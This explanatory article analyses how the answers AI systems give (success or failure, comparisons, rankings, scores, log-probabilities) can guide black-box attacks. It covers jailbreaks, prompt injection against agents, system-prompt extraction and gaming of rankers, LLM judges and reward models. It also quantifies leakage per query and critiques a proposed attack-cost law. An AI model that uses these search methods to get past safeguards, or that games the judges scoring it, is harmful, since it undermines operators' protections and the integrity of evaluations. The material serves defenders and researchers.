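# Scores, rankings and comparisons as an attack oracle against AI systems

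## How an answer about which input is better can guide an attack

An attack oracle is any system whose answers reveal to an attacker whether a candidate input is closer to the attacker's goal. Many AI systems are unintentionally attack oracles, including shopping assistants that rank kettles by suitability and language models that grade essays. A seller can edit a kettle's description, resubmit it and see from the new ranking whether the edit helped. With enough edits, the seller can work towards a description that the assistant ranks first, without knowing how the assistant works.

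A query is one request to such a system together with the answer it returns. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only these answers, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (which show how the output would shift with a small change to each part of the input). In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they use interfaces that already exist for ordinary customers. Without gradients, the attacker can't calculate which way to change the input and has to try a change and see how the answer differs.

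An attacker can make only a limited number of queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines the query budget as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. In practice, the limit depends on how much the attacker can spend and how many queries they can send without raising suspicion. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that a million queries to one commercial image filter would cost about $2,400. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* that a burst of queries can also look like an attempt to overload the service.

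Attackers also usually control only part of what the system reads. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which concerns models that pick one of several options, separates four cases. The attacker may write part of the text the model must handle (a support ticket, say), append words to the description of one option, add a new option, or change how characters are encoded in a way no reader would notice.

### The kinds of answer

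Systems return six main kinds of answer:

- *Success or failure*: a bare verdict on one input. A filter blocks a message or lets it through; a classifier outputs a label and nothing else.
- *Best-of-n choice*: the one candidate the system picks out of n, with no information about the order of the rest.
- *Pairwise comparison*: which of two candidates is better.
- *Ranking*: an ordering of several candidates, complete or only of the top few.
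- *Score*: a number for one input or response, such as 7 out of 10.
- *Log-probabilities*: numbers that show how likely a language model found each word or word fragment. They can reveal that a model has moved closer to producing a certain word even when its visible reply has not changed.

It helps to say which kind of oracle an attack uses. In older work, "oracle attack" often meant an attack that used scores, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) objected in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the word "oracle" does not convey what information the attacker has.

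The same model can often give several of these kinds of answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that assess one text at a time, two at a time or a whole list, and that return scores, rankings or a selection. Attackers can also convert one kind of answer into another. Subtracting one score from another gives a comparison, and a ranking of ten products contains 45 pairwise comparisons, nine of which involve any given product. Recovering scores or rankings from comparisons is harder because a single comparison carries at most one bit.

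Log-probabilities, the most informative of the six, are disappearing from the strongest commercial models. In April 2026, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) listed GPT-5 and Claude as returning no probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning them for the 20 most likely word fragments at each step. Access has since narrowed. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra. A single user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash did. Attackers targeting current frontier models will therefore mostly have to rely on coarser answers.

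### Hill climbing on a product description

Coarse answers are enough for a simple search such as hill climbing, in which the attacker makes random changes to a single candidate and keeps each change only if the answer indicates that it helped.

Suppose a seller wants an automatic ranker to favour a kettle for the request "a kettle for a small kitchen". The description starts as "Electric kettle, 1.7 litres, steel". In every round the seller makes one change, submits the old and new versions together, and gets back only the name of the better one. Five rounds might go like this:

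| Round | Change tried | New version is | Seller's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add "boils in four minutes" | better | keep |
| 2 | Replace "electric kettle" with "premium hot-water solution" | worse | undo |
| 3 | Add "switches off by itself" | better | keep |
| 4 | Delete "steel" | worse | undo |
| 5 | Add "base fits a narrow worktop" | better | keep |

The seller now has "Electric kettle, 1.7 litres, steel, boils in four minutes, switches off by itself, base fits a narrow worktop". Five queries produced three improvements. The seller still doesn't know why the "premium" wording failed, how much the boiling time helped, or where the kettle ranks among its competitors.

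Let $f(x)$ be the ranker's hidden valuation of a text $x$, and let $x'$ be an altered version of that text. The attacker moves to $x'$ if $f(x') > f(x)$ and otherwise stays at $x$. This rule uses only the sign of $f(x') - f(x)$, so an interface that reveals which text the ranker prefers is enough to run the search. The search can stall at a text that every small change makes worse, even though a complete rewrite would do better.

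The same loop works with most other answer types. With a best-of-n choice, the seller can submit the current text along with several variants and continue from the winner. With a ranking against fixed competitors, the seller may miss small gains, because a description can improve without overtaking the next product.

Answers that report only success or failure are harder to use, because as long as every candidate fails, the answers are identical and the attacker can't tell which candidate is closer to succeeding. Brendel and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack on image classifiers by starting with a heavily altered image that already fools the model. The attack then moves in small random steps towards the original picture, keeping only steps after which the model is still wrong. *ADBA* (2024) turns bare labels into comparisons more directly. It tries two directions of change at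 the same strength, and if only one fools the classifier, that direction is better.

The kettle example has a commercial counterpart in generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing content so that AI-driven search shows it more prominently. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, built a testbed of 13,746 shopping requests, each with ten Amazon listings, and had language models rank the listings. They wrote fifteen sets of instructions for rewriting a description. Most of these did worse than a one-sentence request to make the product rank higher, and an advertising style lowered a product by about two places out of ten when GPT-5 did the ranking. They then gave another model the rank changes that each set of instructions had produced and had it revise the instructions repeatedly. Results improved in 63 of 75 combinations of instructions and ranker, and the loss from the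 advertising style almost disappeared. This loop depends on feedback just as the toy one does, but it also uses the size of each rank change, and a language model proposes the revisions instead of chance.

Not all such searches are attacks. The best instructions in that study converged on factual, well-organised descriptions that matched what buyers asked for. Even when Bagga and colleagues started from manipulative instructions, such as demands for extreme superlatives, and told the rankers to flag dubious listings, the search moved towards sober prose. The result of a search depends on what the system rewards, and the answer "better" looks the same whether an honest improvement or a trick produced it.

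### Who would attack, and why

In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the target model's own comparisons of inputs to guide the search for three kinds of attack. In the first, known as a jailbreak, a user tries to get a reply that the model's safety training forbids. In the second, an outsider plants instructions in a document or web page so that an AI agent reading it will take an action its owner never requested. In the third, the attacker alters an image to make a model misidentify it.

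Other systems are built mainly to produce verdicts. Developers train reward models on human preferences to score responses, then use the scores to train other models or select their outputs. Someone who can query a reward model might look for text that scores well without being good. A model trained on those scores can also learn to produce such text without an attacker, because training reinforces whatever scores highly. Al Masoud and colleagues report that benchmarks, training pipelines and AI-assisted review now use LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts in place of a human. Anyone whose work is evaluated this way has a reason to find out what the judge scores highly.

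The motive for attacking search rankers is money, because people click far more on results near the top. Zhou and colleagues describe how rival sellers could profit from changing only the relative order of a few leading products, and they demonstrated such an attack on the image search of JD, a large Chinese online retailer. Publishers of software tools have a similar incentive, since they gain when AI agents choose their tools. Leaderboards, which rank AI models by test results, bring publicity and customers to the developers near the top. A developer who can submit many versions and see each result may learn about the hidden test as well as the model.

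### Learning from answers and moving the verdict

How much an attacker learns from each answer is separate from how easily anyone can change the system's verdict, though discussions of these attacks often confuse the two. A ranker that considers only price and verified specifications could publish full scores and still be hard to influence. If a ranker promotes any description that contains a customer quotation, hiding its output from sellers does little to protect it, because they can add quotations without seeing the results.

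*Antares-Smaug* distinguishes a non-adaptive attacker, who uses one fixed string, from an adaptive one, who tries many strings on each item and keeps the best. The fixed string's success indicates how easily the verdict can be changed, and any extra success by the adaptive attacker indicates how much the answers helped.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) report figures for both in *GEO-Bench*. They tried to raise 729 items, mostly products, in lists ranked by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They measured gain as the number of places an item climbed divided by the largest climb the list allows, so 1 means a jump from last to first.

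| Method | Access to the ranker | Mean gain | Items moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gradient-based suffixes | weights, but not the ranking prompt | 0.013–0.031 | 0–10% |
| One persuasive suffix | none | 0.053 | 7% |
| Best rewriting style | none | 0.125 | 22% |
| Tree search over suffixes | the ranker's answers | 0.179 | 24% |

The same attacker model wrote the persuasive suffix and the tree-search suffixes, but the tree search tested its suffixes on the ranker, using about 74 calls per item, and developed the ones that ranked highest. This more than tripled the gain, so the ranker's answers were clearly valuable. But a plain rewrite that never queried the ranker achieved most of the tree search's gain, and the gap between the two was not statistically significant once Nimase and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. A platform that hid every answer from sellers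 would have stopped the tree search but left them an alternative almost as strong. The gradient-based row shows that access to the ranker's weights does not guarantee a strong attack, because the suffixes those attackers optimised with the weights worked poorly under a prompt they had not seen.

Answers from one system can also help an attacker against another. Suffixes that the tree search found on Llama gained 0.160 on a Qwen model and 0.187 on a Mistral model, but only 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini. Bagga and colleagues kept GPT-5 and Claude out of the feedback loop, and the revised instructions helped on those rankers as well. A company that closes its own interface can therefore still face attacks developed on other systems.

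### From image classifiers to language models

NIST counts attacks on spam filters in 2004 among the early cases, but most of the methods come from later work on image classifiers, where barely noticeable changes to pixels can change the label. Early black-box attacks on these networks relied on scores. *ZOO* (2017) used them to estimate the gradient, which the attacker could not see, and performed about as well as a leading attack with full access to the model. Later that year, Brendel and colleagues presented the first effective attack on large image models that used only the final label. Ilyas and colleagues then measured how many more queries an attack needs when the model returns less information. To force a classifier into a randomly chosen wrong label, their attacks needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability,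 and 2.7 million with the label alone. All three succeeded at least 90% of the time. Those figures reflect the algorithms of 2018. NIST says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error. Many language models return only text, with no score and no fixed set of labels, so attackers first turned to substitute models or to a second language model that graded each attempt. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the target itself which of two inputs came closer to the goal.

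## How many bits each kind of answer can give away

Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries to fool an image classifier that returned only a label as one that returned every class probability. One way to explain such gaps is to count the bits each answer can reveal. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely.

Let $T$ be what the attacker wants to know, such as which input on a long list works, and let $Z$ be the system's answer to one query. The leakage is the mutual information

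$$I(Z;T) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid T).$$

The entropy $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$ measures how uncertain the attacker is about the answer before it arrives. $H(Z \mid T)$ is the uncertainty left if the attacker already knew $T$, which comes from randomness in the system. Since $H(Z \mid T)$ can't be negative, the leakage $H(Z) - H(Z \mid T)$ is at most $H(Z)$. With $k$ possible answers, entropy is largest when they are all equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 k$. An interface that can return $k$ different answers therefore leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits per query, whatever the attacker asks.

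| Kind of answer | Ceiling in general | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | $\log_2 2$ | blocked or let through | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | $\log_2 2$ | no ties allowed | 1 |
| Best-of-n choice | $\log_2 n$ | n = 8 | 3 |
| Ranking of the top k out of m | $\log_2 \frac{m!}{(m-k)!}$ | top three of eight | 8.4 |
| Full ranking of m | $\log_2 m!$ | m = 8 | 15.3 |
| Score | $\log_2$ of the number of possible values | whole numbers from 1 to 10 | 3.3 |
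| Log-probabilities | the same, added up over all the numbers | 20 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values | 320 |

A ranking of ten products contains 45 pairwise comparisons but gives away at most 21.8 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A seller who edits one product's description and already knows the order of the nine competitors learns only which of ten places that product took, which is at most 3.3 bits.

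The maximum number of bits per query can also be misleading when a service charges by the amount of text it reads. Picking the best of eight texts gives away at most 0.38 bits per text submitted, compared with 0.5 for a pairwise comparison and 1.9 for a full ranking of eight.

Actual leakage is usually well below the ceiling. If the seller is already 90% sure that an edit will make a description worse, the comparison carries at most 0.47 bits, because the seller can usually predict the answer. Some bits are also irrelevant to the goal. If a model ranks eight failed jailbreak attempts by length or politeness, even the full 15.3 bits would be little help in finding an attempt that works.

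### One working input in a million

Suppose an attacker has a list of a million candidate inputs, exactly one of which works, and the system reveals only success or failure. Testing candidates at random takes a million queries on average, or about half a million if the attacker never repeats a candidate. A success-or-failure answer can carry up to one bit, but here failure is so likely that the first answer carries only about 0.00002 bits on average.

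Now suppose each answer reveals which half of the remaining list contains the working input. Identifying one item in a million takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 = 19.9$ bits, so 20 such answers are enough. A best-of-eight choice can at best reveal which of eight equal parts contains the input, which would finish the search in seven answers.

Errors sharply increase the number of queries needed. If each halving answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it carries $1 - h(p)$ bits, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy. At 60% accuracy ($p = 0.4$), each answer carries 0.029 bits, and the minimum number of queries rises to nearly 700.

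| Each answer is right | Bits per answer | Floor on queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 686 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | about 69,000 |

Near 50%, halving the system's edge over a coin toss quadruples the number of queries.

An attacker can come close to this floor. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), $\log_2 n / (1-h(p))$ queries are both necessary and sufficient on average to find a position in a long ordered list of $n$ items, if the chance of a wrong result is to shrink towards zero. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out what a stricter limit on that chance costs. For an error probability of at most $\delta$, the average number of queries is approximately

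$$(1-\delta)\,\frac{\log_2 n}{1-h(p)} \;+\; \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{D}, \qquad D = (1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

$D$ is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an answer gives, on average, for the true hypothesis over a false one. In the million-item example with 60% accuracy and a 1% limit on error, finding the item takes about 680 queries and confirming it takes about 110 more.

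These figures assume that a repeated question gets a fresh chance of a correct answer. A deterministic ranker, however, will misjudge the same pair in the same way every time. Gu and Xu point out that no algorithm can reliably sort a whole list correctly if it may compare each pair only once and some answers are wrong.

One comparison seldom rules out half of the real candidates. Halving needs a list with a known order, such as a list of prices, where one comparison rules out everything on one side. Nobody has a million prompts sorted by how close they are to working. When a system ranks one text above another, the attacker learns about those two texts and has to guess what the result implies for the rest. The number of queries a practical search takes depends on how good those guesses are and on the search method's convergence rate, which is a separate calculation. The label-only attack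 by Ilyas and colleagues needed millions of queries even though a label can carry a bit or more, so it used almost none of that capacity.

### A proposed law for attacks on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a law that would turn leakage directly into attack cost. They claimed that an attacker who tolerates a failure probability $\varepsilon$ needs at least

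$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the most that any single query can leak, and that a known statistical test comes close to this minimum. If so, doubling the leakage would halve the number of queries, while reducing the tolerated failure rate from 1% to 0.01% would only double it. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, presents the formula as a budget for defenders. A service that leaks $I$ bits per query and allows $N$ queries an hour would hold every attacker to $N \cdot I$ bits of progress an hour.

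Kaneko and Baldwin tested the law on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They ran three types of attack: extracting the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt), jailbreaking, and relearning, which recovers articles the researchers had made the model unlearn. They describe using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks, so the evidence on the other two attacks comes from the five OLMo and Llama models.

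Each attack ran at four levels of disclosure: the answer text alone, the text with log-probabilities, the text with the model's visible reasoning, and all three together. An attack stopped when it succeeded or reached 2,000 queries. A jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply as harmful, while the other attacks succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. The researchers estimated leakage by training a small language model on the visible output and the success label.

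Attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer text alone, about a hundred with log-probabilities, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted queries against estimated leakage on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The fitted slopes for adaptive attacks were between −1.03 and −0.97 for every model. Non-adaptive attacks, which only paraphrased the request repeatedly, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. Making the models' output less random raised the number of queries needed but left the adaptive slope near −1.

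### Where the proof goes wrong

A simple case contradicts the lower bound. Let $T$ be a yes/no fact, with both values equally likely, and suppose the system reveals it without error. The answer leaks one bit, so one query is enough to learn $T$. But with a tolerated error of 0.1%, the formula gives a minimum of ten queries.

The mistake lies in the use of Fano's inequality, which links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. Researchers use it to prove limits that no algorithm can beat, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, survey its uses from group testing to convex optimisation. For a yes/no target, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the final guess is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ (and $\varepsilon$ is below one half), at most $h(\varepsilon)$ bits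 remain. The queries must have supplied the difference:

$$N \cdot I \ge 1 - h(\varepsilon).$$

The right-hand side is 0.92 for a 1% error and 0.99 for a 0.1% error, and it never exceeds 1. Fano's inequality therefore never gives a lower bound above $1/I$ queries here, however certain the attacker wants to be. Kaneko and Baldwin start from the same inequality and note that the remaining uncertainty is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. That is true for small errors, but substituting it gives $N \cdot I \ge 1 - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so the inequality holds for any number of queries.

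The argument has a different fault when the target is a long secret such as a system prompt. If there are $K$ equally likely secrets, Fano's inequality gives $N \cdot I \ge (1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1$. Kaneko and Baldwin derive this correctly, then replace the right-hand side with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ because it is smaller when $K$ is large. For a secret with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and a tolerated error of 1%, the full bound is $989/I$ queries and the simplified one is $6.6/I$. The simplified bound is valid but about 150 times weaker, because it does not depend on the length of the secret, which accounts for nearly all of the required queries.

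When answers are tested sequentially, the number needed grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester collects answers one at a time and adds to a running total the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester stops when the total passes a threshold in either direction, and that threshold grows roughly in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average, a classical result that *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) restates. The average gain per answer is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ between the hypotheses, so the test needs about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/D$ observations, as Balsubramani (2026) states in *Instance-dependent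 sequential limits as an exact information ledger*.

The choice of divisor matters a lot for the 60% comparison. An attacker who wants to settle one yes/no question with at most a 1% chance of error can repeat it until one answer leads the other by 12. A lemma proved by Gu and Xu shows that this takes at most 60 queries on average. *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (2025) gives a lower limit for all sequential tests, $\log(1/3\varepsilon)/D$, which is 43 here. The supposed minimum, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, is 229, which is more than the attacker needs on average.

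Kaneko and Baldwin do use Wald's test, in the half of their argument meant to show that an attacker can reach the minimum. There they equate mutual information with the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction. For a fair-coin target it is in fact the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as *A Tight Composition Theorem for the Randomized Query Complexity of Partial Functions* (2020) proves. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of answers when the truth is "no" and "yes". The definition, as *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) writes it out, measures each distribution against their midpoint and not against the other:

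$$I(Z;T) = \tfrac12 D(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D(p_1 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_0+p_1).$$

For a comparison that is right 99% of the time, the average of the two divergences is 6.5 bits, but an answer can give away at most 1 bit about a yes/no fact. The correct value is 0.92 bits.

This half of the theorem still holds despite the error, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never smaller than the mutual information. So, up to a constant, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries are enough to settle a yes/no question. An attacker may succeed with fewer, so a provider who set rate limits by this number would overestimate the safety margin.

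In Gu and Xu's formula for noisy search, the number of queries needed to find the right item is $\log_2 n$ divided by the mutual information, and the number needed to be sure of it is a multiple of $\log_2(1/\delta)$ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The proposed law mismatches these terms by dividing $\log_2(1/\delta)$ by the mutual information.

### What holds for weak signals

The number of queries an attacker needs is approximately inversely proportional to leakage when each answer leaks little. As *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) notes, Fisher information, which measures how much a distribution shifts when a parameter changes slightly, gives a second-order approximation of both the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences. The first is about four times the second when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are close. At 60% accuracy, for example, they are 0.117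 and 0.029 bits. Settling a yes/no question then takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/(4I)$ queries. Halving a weak leak still doubles this number, but the attacker needs only about a quarter as many queries as the proposed law implies. For stronger signals the ratio between the divergences changes, reaching seven at 99% accuracy, so the number of queries is no longer inversely proportional to leakage.

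"Weak" here must mean that every possible answer is almost as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. This excludes cases where one answer is rare but decisive. For example, the verdict on a candidate with a one-in-a-million chance of success leaks very little information on average, but a single success ends the search.

Another reason jailbreaks fit the theory badly is that the theorem treats $T$ as a fixed fact that the attacker gradually uncovers. But Kaneko and Baldwin also define $T$ as something the attacker computes from the reply, such as whether the attack succeeded, which can change with every prompt. An attacker who is 99.9% sure that one prompt fails still has to find another that works. The unknown in a jailbreak is closer to which prompt works, as in the list of a million, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to find that out.

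### What the measurements can support

The drop from a thousand queries to a few dozen was measured, so it doesn't depend on the proof. The slopes are harder to interpret. Kaneko and Baldwin say that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The discrepancy is small, since that slope was −1.03. More importantly, a slope near −1 is weak evidence for this particular formula. A formula that predicted a quarter as many queries would have the same slope, because a constant factor shifts the line without tilting it.

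Part of the relation may also follow from how the quantities are defined. Leakage about a success label can't exceed the label's entropy. If attempts succeed independently at a fixed rate, lowering that rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the average number of queries by ten and cuts the label's entropy to about a seventh, from 0.081 to 0.011 bits. Queries and leakage would then move in opposite directions even if the attacker learned nothing from failures. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paraphrasing attacks would then show the same pattern, and they don't. Their flat slopes fit a simpler account, in which extra disclosure raised the estimated leakage but didn't help an attacker who ignored it.

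The MBZUAI researchers used estimation methods designed to give lower bounds on mutual information, a choice they call conservative. But an underestimate of $I$ makes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ too large, so a provider relying on it would think an attack harder than it is. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are approximations and that real services can leak through other channels, such as response times. The cap of 2,000 queries per attack adds some uncertainty about the attacks that need the most queries. The paper's conclusion refers to a median of "thousands of queries" per jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with that cap.

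One of the two adaptive attacks was greedy coordinate gradient, which normally uses a model's gradients to choose changes to a string appended to the request. GPT-4o-mini is available only through an interface that returns no gradients, so Kaneko and Baldwin used a version that works without them, as their appendix explains. It tried alternatives for one piece of the string at a time and kept the one that most increased the likelihood of words signalling acceptance relative to words signalling refusal. Despite its name, this version is a score-based search much like hill climbing. In the other adaptive attack, a second language model rewrote refused requests, using whatever extra output the target disclosed as feedback.

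Where the interface returned log-probabilities, the score-based search used them directly. Where it returned only text, the researchers estimated the likelihoods by sampling replies, and the appendix doesn't specify whether those samples counted as queries. If they did, part of the tenfold gap between text and log-probabilities comes from sampling repeatedly to estimate a number that the other interface returns at once. An attacker using this search method would need those extra queries, but a method designed for text-only answers might need far fewer. If the samples didn't count, the text-only attacks used more than a thousand queries in total. The appendix also doesn't specify how many alternatives the search tried at each position. A language model's vocabulary typically contains tens of thousands of word fragments, so testing all of them would have exhausted the 2,000-query cap before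 the search made its first choice.

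## How a search climbs using only comparisons or rankings

A comparison reveals at most one bit, while a score printed to several decimal places can reveal many. Even so, on well-behaved problems, a search that uses only comparisons is often not many times slower than one that uses scores, because many search methods use scores mainly to decide which of two candidates is better.

The simplest case has one number to adjust. Suppose a seller can set the brightness of a product photo anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and an image ranker places photos lower the further they are from one particular brightness. The seller compares 382 with 618, and 618 wins. The best setting can't be below 382, because 382 would then be closer to it than 618 and would have won. So the seller discards everything below 382 and compares 618 with a new photo at 764. If 618 wins again, the seller also discards everything above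 764.

This is golden-section search. The test points are spaced according to the golden ratio, so the winner of one comparison is already in the right place for the next, and each round needs only one new photo. Each comparison shrinks the interval to 61.8% of its length, so fifteen comparisons shrink it from 1,000 units to about 0.7.

Halving the interval each time would take only ten comparisons. The seller could come close to that by always comparing two almost identical settings on either side of the middle, but only if the ranker reliably orders such similar photos. A search that uses exact scores can be faster still. If the score followed a parabola, the seller could calculate its peak from three scores. Hiding the score would still have added only about a dozen queries to the seller's search.

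### When some comparisons are wrong

Rankers and judges make mistakes, especially when two candidates are nearly equal. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how much this slows a search. They minimise instead of maximising, so from here on $f(x)$ is a loss, which is lower for inputs closer to the attacker's goal. Their noisy comparison oracle correctly names the better of $x$ and $y$ with probability at least

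$$\frac12 + \min\{\delta_0,\; \mu\,|f(y)-f(x)|^{\kappa-1}\}.$$

The part after ½ is the oracle's edge over a coin toss. The constant $\mu$ scales this edge, $\delta_0$ caps it, and $\kappa$ determines how quickly it fades as the two losses approach each other. The edge is the same for every pair when $\kappa = 1$ and shrinks in proportion to the gap between the losses when $\kappa = 2$. A system that adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each score and reports which noisy score is lower also has $\kappa = 2$, so $\kappa = 2$ is the fair case for comparing noisy scores with noisy comparisons.

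Jamieson and colleagues considered losses that are strongly convex and smooth, meaning roughly that they form a single bowl that is nowhere too flat or too sharply curved. Let $d$ be the number of settings the attacker can adjust and $T$ the number of comparisons. For $\kappa > 1$, they proved that the worst-case error of the best possible search lies between

$$c\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2(\kappa-1)}} \quad\text{and}\quad C\,d\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2(\kappa-1)}},$$

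where $c$ and $C$ do not depend on $d$ or $T$, apart from logarithmic factors in $C$. At $\kappa = 2$, the error therefore falls as $T^{-1/2}$. They also proved that no search using noisy scores can beat $T^{-1/2}$. A search with noisy scores can reach that rate by turning pairs of scores into comparisons. Noisy scores and the matching noisy comparisons thus give the same rate.

Their algorithm picks one of the $d$ settings at random, searches along it much as the seller did with brightness, and then picks another. It repeats each comparison until the majority is clear. The number of repeats explains the rate. Near the bottom of a bowl, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so two points about $\eta$ apart differ in loss by about $\eta^2$. At $\kappa = 2$ the edge is also about $\eta^2$, and settling a comparison takes about $1/\eta^4$ repeats, because halving the edge quadruples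 the number needed. The remaining error $\varepsilon$ is about $\eta^2$, so the number of repeats is about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

| κ | Edge over a coin toss on close pairs | Queries needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | a limited number of extra queries |
| 1.5 | proportional to the square root of the gap | 10 times as many |
| 2 | proportional to the gap | 100 times as many |
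| 3 | proportional to the square of the gap | 10,000 times as many |

At $\kappa = 1$, by contrast, every comparison needs roughly the same number of repeats however close the search is to its goal, so the error falls exponentially. Jamieson and colleagues proved that it can fall no faster than $e^{-c_1T/d}$ and that their algorithm achieves about $e^{-c_2\sqrt{T/d}}$. These comparisons help the search more than noisy scores do. A system would produce them if it worked out the correct order and then reversed a fixed share of its answers at random, which protects it much less than adding noise to the scores before comparing them. However, repeats help only if their errors are independent, and a deterministic ranker gives the same answer each time.

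The rates match only in their dependence on $T$. At $\kappa = 2$, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $d$, which corresponds to a factor of $d^2$ in queries. With 100 settings, the theorem therefore determines the number of queries needed to reach a given error only to within a factor of 10,000, and the same uncertainty applies to noisy scores. The number of queries also depends on the shape of the bowl. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives a method for which, when the edge is proportional to the gap in loss, the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for strongly convex losses but as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for smooth convex losses that may be nearly flat around the minimum.

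### Finding a direction without a score

An attacker with many settings to adjust wants to know which combination of changes helps most. Exact scores make this easy. The attacker scores the starting point, then nudges each of the $d$ settings in turn and scores each result. These $d+1$ scores are enough to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest and how steep the change is.

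Comparisons can also find the direction of fastest improvement, even if no score exists. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) assumes only an order of preference among points. The points exactly as good as the current one form a surface, and the direction of fastest improvement is perpendicular to it. Comparing the current point with a slightly shifted one shows which side of the surface the shifted point is on. With two settings, the attacker can repeatedly halve the angle between a direction that helps and one that hurts until they find a direction that runs almost along the surface. The best direction is perpendicular to that one. With $d$ settings, the method finds $d-1$ such directions, which leaves only one line perpendicular to all of them.

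Finding the direction to accuracy $\varepsilon$ this way takes on the order of $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, and Scheinberg and Xiong proved that any method needs at least about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For 100 settings and an accuracy of 0.01, $d\log_2(d/\varepsilon)$ is about 1,300, compared with 101 exact scores. The actual number of comparisons also depends on a constant that the theorem does not specify.

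Comparisons can't reveal how steep the loss is, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the losses, such as doubling them all, leaves every comparison unchanged. This limitation can also help the searcher. Matsui, Kumagai and Kanamori (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Block Coordinate Descent Methods based on Pairwise Comparison Oracle*, noted that their guarantee for error-free comparisons still holds for a badly shaped loss, provided some order-preserving rescaling turns it into a suitable bowl.

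*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) removes most of the handicap of not knowing the steepness, which the fastest gradient methods use to set the size of their steps. In each round, its method estimates the direction of fastest increase and searches along a line in the opposite direction. It adds the estimated direction to a running total of all the directions so far, then searches a plane through the starting point that contains both the new point and the running total. Every step needs only comparisons.

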